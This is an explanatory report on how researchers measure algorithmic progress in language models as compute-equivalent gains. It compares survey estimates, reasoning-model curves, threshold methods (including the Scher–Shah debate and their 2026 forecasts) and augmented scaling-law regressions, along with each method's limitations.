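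A result on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, illustrates the first method. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to solve the problems and trained a "verifier" to rate 100 candidate solutions to each problem and pick the best. A 6-billion-parameter model with the verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times the compute, which implies a gain of more than 26 times.

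One technique often had very different gains on different benchmarks:

| Technique | Largest gain | Gains on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving similar text from a database while predicting words | 43 on a set of Wikipedia articles | 8 to 17 on general web text, almost none on two others |
| Adding solved examples to the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | About 2 on tests of physical reasoning and conversation |
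| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 67 on a letter puzzle | About 9 on GSM8K, less on several others |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Over 67 on two hard mathematics and science tests | About 5 on two easier ones |

Most of the gains in the survey are above 5, and many are above 20. Davidson and colleagues' summary on Epoch AI's website gives a typical range of 5 to 20, while Ho's 2026 essay gives 5 to 30 for the same work. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. Running the improved model sometimes took no more compute than before and sometimes took 100 times as much.

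#### Why some of the gains are implausible

The fitted lines produced the strangest results. Minerva is Google's PaLM language model after fine-tuning on the cleaned scientific text. Its developers tested it with and without majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against log compute and obtained these gains:

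| Benchmark | Fine-tuning alone | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| Science subjects of MMLU | 5 | 12 |

They call some of these figures implausibly high and attribute them to the straight-line fit. That seems right. If PaLM's scores on MATH were still near the floor, the line through them would be shallow, whereas a sigmoid would steepen as compute increased and reach Minerva's score at a much lower level of compute.

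The estimate for LATS, a scaffolding method, on a test of multi-step questions uses even less data. Davidson and colleagues had scores for only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed by 15 points for roughly a tenfold difference in compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier scaffold, which implies a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They describe this estimate as very uncertain.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning twice. The first estimate used PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. A well-trained model of that size would have scored higher, so scaling up looked less effective than it was and the gain looked larger. The second estimate used Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, whose training text was probably better matched to their size. On seven of eight benchmarks the gain was between 1.2 and 2.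 On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, it was 0.05, even though step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. Without step-by-step reasoning, the 175-billion-parameter model had scored below the 52-billion one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher score corresponded to less compute. Davidson and colleagues discard the 0.05 figure as meaningless.

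The second set of benchmarks also includes fewer symbolic and mathematical tasks than the first. The drop from 9 or more to below 2 is therefore partly a correction for PaLM's poor balance and partly a real difference between tasks.

#### Which way the errors run

Several choices raise the published figures. When more than one pair of models was available for a benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest gain, and they then reported the benchmarks they considered most representative. The researchers whose papers they drew on also had reasons to choose tests on which a new technique did well, and to compare it with a larger model when that comparison was flattering. Figures that are lower bounds may instead be too low, since the true gain may be far above the compute ratio of the two available models.

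A high gain can also come from a benchmark on which extra compute barely helps, because almost any improvement is then equivalent to a very large amount of compute. In the extreme case, a plain language model cannot do a task such as operating laboratory equipment at all, and no amount of extra training compute would let it match the improved model. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the scaffolding techniques.

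Two of their estimates compare models from different families, so the gains also include differences in architecture and data. One is for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT. Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT used 4 to 24 times as much training compute as Orca, and they chose a gain of 10 from the middle of that range. They note that this technique cannot improve the largest models, because it needs a better model as the teacher.

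The gains also can't simply be multiplied together when a developer combines several techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too few results to test this. A later analysis, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to project how such gains would add up and listed problems with the compute-equivalent gain itself among its main limitations. It also relied on an "average task", a concept it called ill-defined, and recommended testing performance on the relevant benchmarks directly.

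### Ho and Berg on reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained further with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. o1 did much better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics tests. In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much extra compute would have been needed to produce the same improvement.

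Ho and Berg fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models against pre-training compute, the compute used in the main training run. For each reasoning model, they found the compute at which the curve reached the model's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. Using GPT-4o's compute for the reasoning models too is a simplification, but they believe the extra reasoning training added less than 20%. They did this for o1-preview, o3 and two settings of o1 that differ in how long the model thinks, on GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition.

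On GPQA Diamond, the compute-equivalent gain from GPT-4o to o1 was a factor of about 9. In Epoch AI's results, GPT-4o scores 49% and o1-preview scores 70%. If scores rose 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, as in the pooled trend, that 21-point difference would correspond to a factor of about 56. The GPT curve must therefore be nearly twice as steep as the pooled trend, or steeper still if the full o1 scored higher than o1-preview.

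One likely cause is that later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute. Ho and Berg acknowledge that they ignored this progress and that doing so probably makes their estimated gains too low. The horizontal positions are also uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, and Epoch AI's own results list it as unknown.

#### Claude and the range of the gains

Anthropic was the only other developer with enough data. Ho and Berg compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without "extended thinking" and with it at three limits on reasoning length. This comparison assumes that 3.7 is the same model as 3.5 with reasoning training added. Anthropic called 3.7 without extended thinking an "upgraded version" of 3.5, which makes the assumption plausible but not certain.

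Across both families and all three benchmarks, the gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg think this central estimate is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, at least on these benchmarks.

The gain for a single model depended strongly on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a thinking limit of 64,000 tokens, had a gain four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The order of the benchmarks also differed between model families. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while Claude showed the reverse.

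Both benchmarks test competition mathematics, so if reasoning simply helped most with the hardest mathematics, we would expect the same order in both families. The reversal could come from different training data or from an error in the slope of one fitted curve, and there are too few models per family to tell which.

The other model families were unusable because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek had also trained DeepSeek-V3, the natural starting point for its reasoning model R1, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already contained some of the improvement.

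#### Reasoning training and longer thinking

A reasoning model does better partly because of its training and partly because it spends longer on each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg used it to separate the two effects. They divided the gains with extended thinking by the gain without it and found the two effects about equal. Because gains multiply, an even split of a total gain of 10 would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

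Some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking increased the output by a further 10 to 20 times, and higher thinking limits tended to produce larger gains. The gain from reasoning training therefore depends on the amount of thinking.

#### Benchmarks with no improvement

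Ho and Berg also looked beyond the three benchmarks for which they could fit curves. They took all the pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's benchmark collection and averaged the scores of each group. The reasoning models scored essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks and more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

These score differences do not translate directly into compute. At Epoch AI's pooled slopes, a five-point improvement would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.6 on GPQA Diamond and 2.0 on MATH Level 5. Where scores barely improved, the compute-equivalent gain is close to 1 whatever the slope. Ho and Berg's examples are GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, and a creative writing test.

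They suggest that reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, because right or wrong answers give a clear signal to learn from. They are cautious about this because reasoning models also did better on a visual test, and several beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended answers. Benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of real tasks that gained nothing is probably higher than 10%.

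Ho and Berg call several parts of their method "quite suspicious". Besides the problems with thinking time and ignored progress, they mention that test questions may have leaked into training data and that they may have paired the wrong models. For example, OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. They still see the results as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

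In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* made the broader claim that reasoning techniques allow the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Ho and Berg's curves support a figure of that size for two mathematics tests and one science test.

### Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3

If two models used the same training compute, the whole difference in their scores comes from better methods or data, and you need only the reference curve to convert it into a gain. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI compares one such pair on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The models are GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

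Published figures support the claim that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 used equal training compute. OpenAI reports in its gpt-oss documentation that training took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. At a typical utilisation of 30 to 50%, the roughly 210,000 hours for gpt-oss-20b come to between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

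GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model with 3.6 billion active parameters, so the same compute would be enough to train it on about 14 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many.

gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on MMLU. Ho used the relation between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to convert the difference into a rate of about 2 to 5× a year. The models are a little over five years apart, so the underlying gain is somewhere between about 40 and 4,000. Turning it into a yearly rate makes a hundredfold uncertainty look like a factor of 2.5.

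The comparison also includes the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before it answers and the reference curve contains only models without that training. Ho and Berg did not measure this effect on MMLU, but if it accounts for a factor of 10, the rest of the gain is about 1.3 to 3.2× a year.

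## Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score

Most of the implausible gains from horizontal shifts came from the reference curve, because its slope was estimated from only a handful of models. The threshold method needs no curve. It fixes a benchmark score and tracks the least training compute needed to reach it as newer models come out. Hernandez and Brown used an early version, with AlexNet's accuracy as the fixed score. To apply the method to language models, an analyst needs only each model's release date, score and training compute.

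### The algorithm

1. Choose a score threshold $\tau$.
2. List the models that score $\tau$ or more in order of release, with their training compute.
3. Keep the first model on the list, and after it every model that used less compute than all the models before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the log compute of the kept models against their release dates, in years.
5. If the line falls by $\beta$ decades a year, the yearly gain is $r = 10^{\beta}$.

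Here is an invented example with a threshold of 50%:

| Model | Released | Score | Training compute (FLOP) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 52% | 10²⁵ | Yes, first above the threshold |
| B | April 2024 | 58% | 3 × 10²⁵ | No, used more than A |
| C | July 2024 | 51% | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| D | September 2024 | 46% | 5 × 10²³ | No, below the threshold |
| E | October 2024 | 55% | 6 × 10²⁴ | No, used more than C |
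| F | January 2025 | 50% | 10²⁴ | Yes |

The three kept models came out six months apart and have log10 compute of 25.0, 24.6 and 24.0. The fitted line falls by 1 over the year, so the yearly gain is a factor of 10.

This calculation makes no assumption about how scores rise with compute, but it uses only half the models. It leaves out B, even though B has the best score in the table, and D, which misses the threshold by four points. If the threshold were 45%, D would set the last record instead of F, and the yearly gain would be 48 instead of 10.

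The line always slopes downwards because each kept model used less compute than the one before it, so the method cannot show efficiency stalling or getting worse. If no model beat F for the next three years, the estimated yearly gain would still be 10, because the fit excludes the time since the last record.

Taking the minimum also favours models whose compute is underestimated. Suppose ten models above a threshold all used the same compute, and the estimates have random errors that are normally distributed in log compute. If the 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way, as for Epoch AI's most confident estimates, the lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about 2.8 times too low. If the interval is a factor of 10, it will be about 8.6 times too low. This bias is zero on average for a single model and grows as more models are added. If the ten models came out over a year, the method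 would show a substantial yearly gain even though nothing had improved.

### Catch-up and the frontier

The threshold method measures catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a score that some model has already reached. In the example, F reaches A's score with a tenth of A's compute. B's advance to 58% does not affect the result.

Frontier progress is the extra capability that a leading developer gets from a given compute budget because its methods have improved. Effective compute, as Hernandez and Brown defined it, measures this kind of progress, and it depends on a hypothetical, such as a developer in 2012 training a model with a 2018 compute budget. If someone had trained that model, we could have used it to measure catch-up progress instead.

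Either rate can be higher. Catch-up may be faster because developers can train small models on the output of a stronger one, and because rivals learn from one company's success that a result is possible and sometimes how to achieve it. But if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, a better method there may be equivalent to a very large multiple of compute.

The catch-up rate determines how soon developers with smaller budgets can reproduce today's best systems. Forecasts of how much AI research could speed up if AI systems did more of it depend on the frontier rate, and the catch-up rate is a poor substitute.

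### Direct estimates on a combined capability scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the threshold method as a check on their main estimate of algorithmic progress, which relies on fitted slopes of capability against compute. They used a single scale of estimated capability that combines 38 benchmarks, rather than scores on one benchmark. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

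The method replaces the threshold with a bucket 0.3 units wide, such as 0.8 to 1.1. The first model in the bucket with a compute estimate starts the series, and later models in the same bucket join it if they used less compute than any before them. A bucket needs three models in its series to give a result. Because the bucket has an upper limit, a much stronger model no longer counts as having reached the lower level.

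Ten buckets, ordered from the weakest models to the strongest, gave yearly gains of 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2, with a median of 10. The 400 and 300 come from buckets that share two thirds of their range, so they probably reflect the same anomaly. Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable" and put it in an appendix.

One of their footnotes gives a more extreme example than the Dota 2 result of a short interval distorting a yearly rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treated as one month's progress and compounded over a year, that fivefold difference becomes a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Most of the difference must have existed already in how the two companies worked.

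They also reversed the method by holding compute fixed. Around each of 19 compute levels, they took all models within a factor of √2 and measured how fast the best estimated capability rose. The median was 0.4 units a year, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

### Scher's estimates

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the threshold method his main analysis. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few entries he believed were wrong, and kept only models whose estimates Epoch AI rates "Confident" or "Likely". The figures mostly leave out training after the main run, which Scher thinks accounts for less than 10% of the compute for most of the models.

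Scher took his scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently. The index then averaged ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, coding tests, a competition mathematics test and two tests in which the model acts as an agent with tools, so his results are not gains on any one benchmark. The algorithm would be the same for GPQA Diamond alone, with a percentage score as the threshold.

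He ran it at every fifth point of the index:

| Index threshold | Models at or above it | Models kept | Period covered | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 |
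| 35 | 30 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7 |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | September 2025 | none |

The highest and lowest figures both come from short periods. At threshold 45, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 330 in under seven months, which annualises to 30,000. The series starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher points out that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. At threshold 50, the figure of 2.1 rests on two models that came out 36 days apart and whose compute differs by about 8%, which is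 too small a difference for any compute estimate to measure accurately.

The median of the twelve gains is 16× a year, or a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also calculates a weighted mean of the slopes in log compute, using weights he chose by judgement. He gave no weight to the four highest thresholds, and less weight to thresholds 5 and 10 than to the rest. This mean corresponds to 57× a year, which is the source of the 60× in his title. Threshold 45 has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the mean. Without it, the remaining weights give about 25× a year.

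The twelve gains are also not independent, because a model that scores 42 counts at every threshold up to 40. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 8.3, several months earlier, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it, so the line for threshold 5 starts from GPT-4's compute. That is much more compute than a score of 5 required, which makes the line steeper than it should be.

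Different choices of data moved Scher's summaries by moderate amounts:

| Models included | Weighted mean, yearly gain | Median yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Confident" and "Likely" compute estimates | 57 | 16 |
| "Confident" estimates only | 47 | 13 |
| All models with an estimate | 55 | 70 |

The gains at individual thresholds changed far more. With all models included, Grok 4 starts the series at threshold 50, and the yearly gain there is 2.65 × 10¹⁶. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months earlier, scores 49.9. Had it scored 50.0, it would have started the series, Grok 4 would have been excluded for using more compute, and this gain would not have appeared.

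Errors in the compute figures had a similar effect in early versions of the analysis, which gave rates of around 200× a year. Scher traced this to a couple of models with very low compute estimates, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, and corrected them by hand. An estimate that is too high usually does no harm, because the model fails to set a record. Checking only the models that look surprisingly efficient removes some of this bias but leaves smaller underestimates.

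The index itself probably adds to the measured speed. It includes tasks such as operating a computer terminal, which hardly any developer trained for in 2023, so it rates that year's models lower than older tests would suggest. Scher accepts this but defends the choice, arguing that people care about the tasks they use models for now. Artificial Analysis also estimated some of the older models' scores without explaining its method. When Scher restricted the data to models released from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself, the median stayed at 17× and the weighted mean rose to 71×.

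#### Two Qwen models

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Scher added 10% for later training:

$$1.1 \times 6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, and Scher puts its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. In its thinking mode, it beat the older model on most tests. At 57× a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend. The pair alone implies a gain of about 46× a year.

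The smaller model also reasons for longer, generating about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. Scher estimates that running the whole index costs about $38 with the smaller model and $3.40 with the larger one. Longer reasoning does not explain the whole gain, though, because the base versions of the two models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason, scored very close to each other on a different set of tests.

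The pair is weak evidence for the trend as a whole. Scher picked these two models partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out, and such models set the trend line.

#### Leaving out one model at a time

Scher tested the influence of single models by removing each record-setter in turn, recomputing the records and refitting the line. He recomputed the records because removing one model can make another a record-setter.

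| Index threshold | Yearly gain with all models | Lowest gain after one removal | Highest gain after one removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 9 | 22 |
| 10 | 70 | 1.2 | 10 million |
| 15 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 33 |
| 25 | 210 | 50 | 320 |
| 30 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| 35 | 26 | 21 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 16 | 9 | 17,000 |
| 45 | 30,000 | 3,300 | 210,000 |

He concluded that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates. The third column supports this, since at eight of the nine thresholds no single removal brings the gain below about 8× a year. The fourth column shows how little any particular figure can be relied on. The test also cannot detect the bias from taking minimums, because when a model whose compute was underestimated is removed, the next-lowest estimate replaces it.

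Scher's overall estimate, which took other studies into account, was lower than his headline figure. He expected catch-up of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Before the analysis, he had believed the rate was 3× a year, a figure from earlier work on pre-training alone.

### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of Ho and colleagues, criticised the analysis in the comments below Scher's post. Shah first argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were largely responsible for the results. Both models are widely thought to be inefficient, with developers who used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so it is easy to match them with less compute. Without them, he expected the method to give results like those of earlier studies. He suggested reporting two numbers, one for catching up with Grok or Llama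 and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Llama 3.1-405B was not the most influential model at threshold 25, the only threshold where it set a record. At thresholds 30, 35 and 40, the gains without either model were 16× to 26×. Shah withdrew the claim. He noted that the steep line at threshold 25 also depended on EXAONE 4.0, a model with 1.2 billion parameters whose score he could not explain. He still thought the weighted mean had changed a lot, given that the analysis had really lost only one data point, Grok 3, and he preferred the median.

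Scher conceded a related weakness, which is that the data leave out many proprietary models because nobody has good compute estimates for them. If the data had included OpenAI's o1, it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level. It may well have used less compute, in which case Grok 3 would not have started a series. Shah was less concerned about this gap because he would usually expect missing models to make the estimate too low.

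Shah also objected that the results varied too widely. Across the different versions of the analysis, single thresholds gave yearly gains from 1.15 to more than 10¹⁶, which he took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher had argued that Ho and colleagues were wrong to distrust the direct method for lack of data, because the slope in their main analysis came from only 12 models in three Llama families. Shah replied that the main problem was that the results spanned too wide a range and depended too much on choices that should not matter, rather than the size of the dataset.

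Scher agreed that no particular output deserved confidence. But he noted that even the low end of the range was mostly above his earlier belief of 3×, and said he had concluded only that catch-up runs at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, rather than 0.5. Shah accepted that 3× is too low for catch-up. He thought gains of 16× to 26× were reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, as a measure of how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score is falling.

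They still disagreed about whether that measure counts as catch-up. Shah argued that it overstates the real rate because developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models are more likely to have reasoning training. Scher accepted the first two as limitations but asked why reasoning should be treated differently from the Transformer, which everybody counts as algorithmic progress. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a result, but a reasoning model moves part of that cost to when the model is used.

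Scher thinks running costs matter little when the concern is catastrophic misuse, because a dangerous task might cost a few dozen dollars to run. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits at about $24 each. Shah thinks today's models are far enough from catastrophic tasks that economically useful work is the better yardstick, and running costs do matter there. In the Qwen pair, one model used one eleventh of the other's training compute but cost about eleven times as much to run on the test.

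### Two forecasts for September 2026

Both men put numbers on their views. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They forecast the least training compute of any model that reaches 65 by 29 September 2026:

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
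| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13 |

Both central forecasts are close to the amount of compute OpenAI used for gpt-oss-20b. Scher had expected Shah to forecast slower catch-up, and so a higher compute figure, but found the two forecasts quite similar. Shah said he expects true catch-up to be slower than his forecast suggests, for the reasons he had already given.

The deadline has passed, but nobody can score the forecasts as written because the index has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version Scher used ran from September to December 2025. Version 4.0 replaced it in January 2026 and dropped three of the ten benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025). By the deadline, only three of the original ten were left.

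The new versions are much harder. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the best models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score fell to 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis's figures. In August 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So eight weeks before the deadline, no model had reached 65 on the new versions with any amount of compute, although many models were by then better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

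The old index is also hard to rebuild, because Artificial Analysis no longer publishes results for new models on the three benchmarks it dropped. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separate and leaves a gap where a model has no published total on version 5.0.

A fairer reading would keep DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the reference model, drop the number 65, and look for the cheapest model that does at least as well on a scale that covers both years. Two such scales exist. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds with the combining method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model 144 on this index and ranks it 100th of 242 models. The other is Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is based on item response theory. *AI Trends* now plots scores over time on this index instead of the Intelligence Index, and uses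 it to set thresholds for falling prices.

Many models would qualify, but scoring the forecasts also requires compute estimates for the small ones. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026, which Willison (2026) called "truly astonishing" for a model of its size. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored only 32.9, though on a slightly different version of the index. If all 27 billion of Qwen's parameters are active and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5, it used about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and above both 80% intervals. To match Shah's central forecast, it would have to have been trained on fewer than 2 trillion tokens. The models most likely to set the record have only a few billion active parameters, so the result depends on how well the best of them scored and how accurately someone can estimate their compute.

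Scoring the forecasts would do little to separate the two men anyway, because their central forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, less than the error in even a confident compute estimate. Their intervals differ more. If required compute had fallen over the year by only 3×, the old estimate that Scher abandoned, the answer would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inside Scher's interval but just outside Shah's.

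## Regressions that separate compute from release date

The threshold method uses only the few models that set a record. A regression can use every model whose performance, compute and release date are known. It fits one equation that predicts performance from compute and date together, and the analyst reads the date term as algorithmic progress. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$P = a + b\,x + c\,t,$$

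where $x$ is log compute, $t$ is the release date in years, and $P$ is a measure of performance that rises in a straight line with log compute. For a benchmark score that follows a sigmoid, $P$ would be the logit of the rescaled score.

The coefficient $b$ is the improvement from ten times more compute at a fixed date, and $c$ is the improvement from one more year at fixed compute. A year of progress is therefore worth $c/b$ decades of compute, and the yearly gain is

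$$r = 10^{c/b}.$$

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points and a year adds 4, the yearly compute-equivalent gain is a factor of $10^{4/6}$, or about 4.6. The equation assumes that every developer's methods improve at the same steady rate, and that a year of progress is equivalent to the same multiple of compute for small and large models.

### Perplexity and the three text collections

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to models released between 2012 and 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They measured how well each model predicts text, because researchers had used the same text-prediction tests throughout that period.

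A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, and lower is better for both. A model with a perplexity of 20 (a loss of about 3.0) is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

The texts came from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and from Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Ho and colleagues gathered results from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the equation needs. These models span eight orders of magnitude in compute. A little under half are Transformers, and most of the others are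 recurrent networks, an older type of language model. To stop a few papers from dominating the fit, they kept at most three models per paper.

### The augmented scaling law

They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the error from having only $D$ tokens of training data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the two errors shrink.

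Ho and colleagues augmented this law with the publication date $Y$. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially from a reference year $Y_0$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}.$$

With $t = Y - Y_0$, the scaling law becomes

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\exp(-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t) + B\,D^{-\beta}\exp(-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t),$$

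with $\alpha_{\text{year}} = \alpha g_N$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta g_D$. The regression estimates the exponents and the date coefficients, and dividing one by the other gives the growth rates $g_N$ and $g_D$. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the growth rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D}$$

years.

The published coefficients are 0.068 for $\alpha$, 0.004 for $\alpha_{\text{year}}$, 0.040 for $\beta$ and 0.036 for $\beta_{\text{year}}$. They give $g_N \approx 0.06$ and $g_D \approx 0.90$, so $T$ is about 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

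There is only poor evidence for the estimated split, which puts nearly all the progress in the use of data. Neither date coefficient differs significantly from zero by itself. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data, one coefficient tended to rise when the other fell, and only their combined effect was stable. Ho wrote in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters. The equation also doesn't separate better algorithms from better text, since either reduces the amount of data needed.

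### Choosing the equation

There are many ways to write such an equation. The three text collections can share their constants, exponents and rates of progress or have their own, and progress can act on parameters, data or both. Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), which makes 90 candidates. They compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, where the software fits the equation to all models except one, predicts the missing model's loss, and repeats this for every model. These are the average squared errors from the first version of the paper, with the best regularisation for each structure:

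| Equation | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Own constants for each text collection, one shared rate of progress | 0.0486 |
| Own constants and own rate of progress for each collection | 0.0485 |
| Progress only through exponents that change over time | 0.063 |
| No progress over time | 0.063 |
| Total compute in place of parameters and data | 0.72 |

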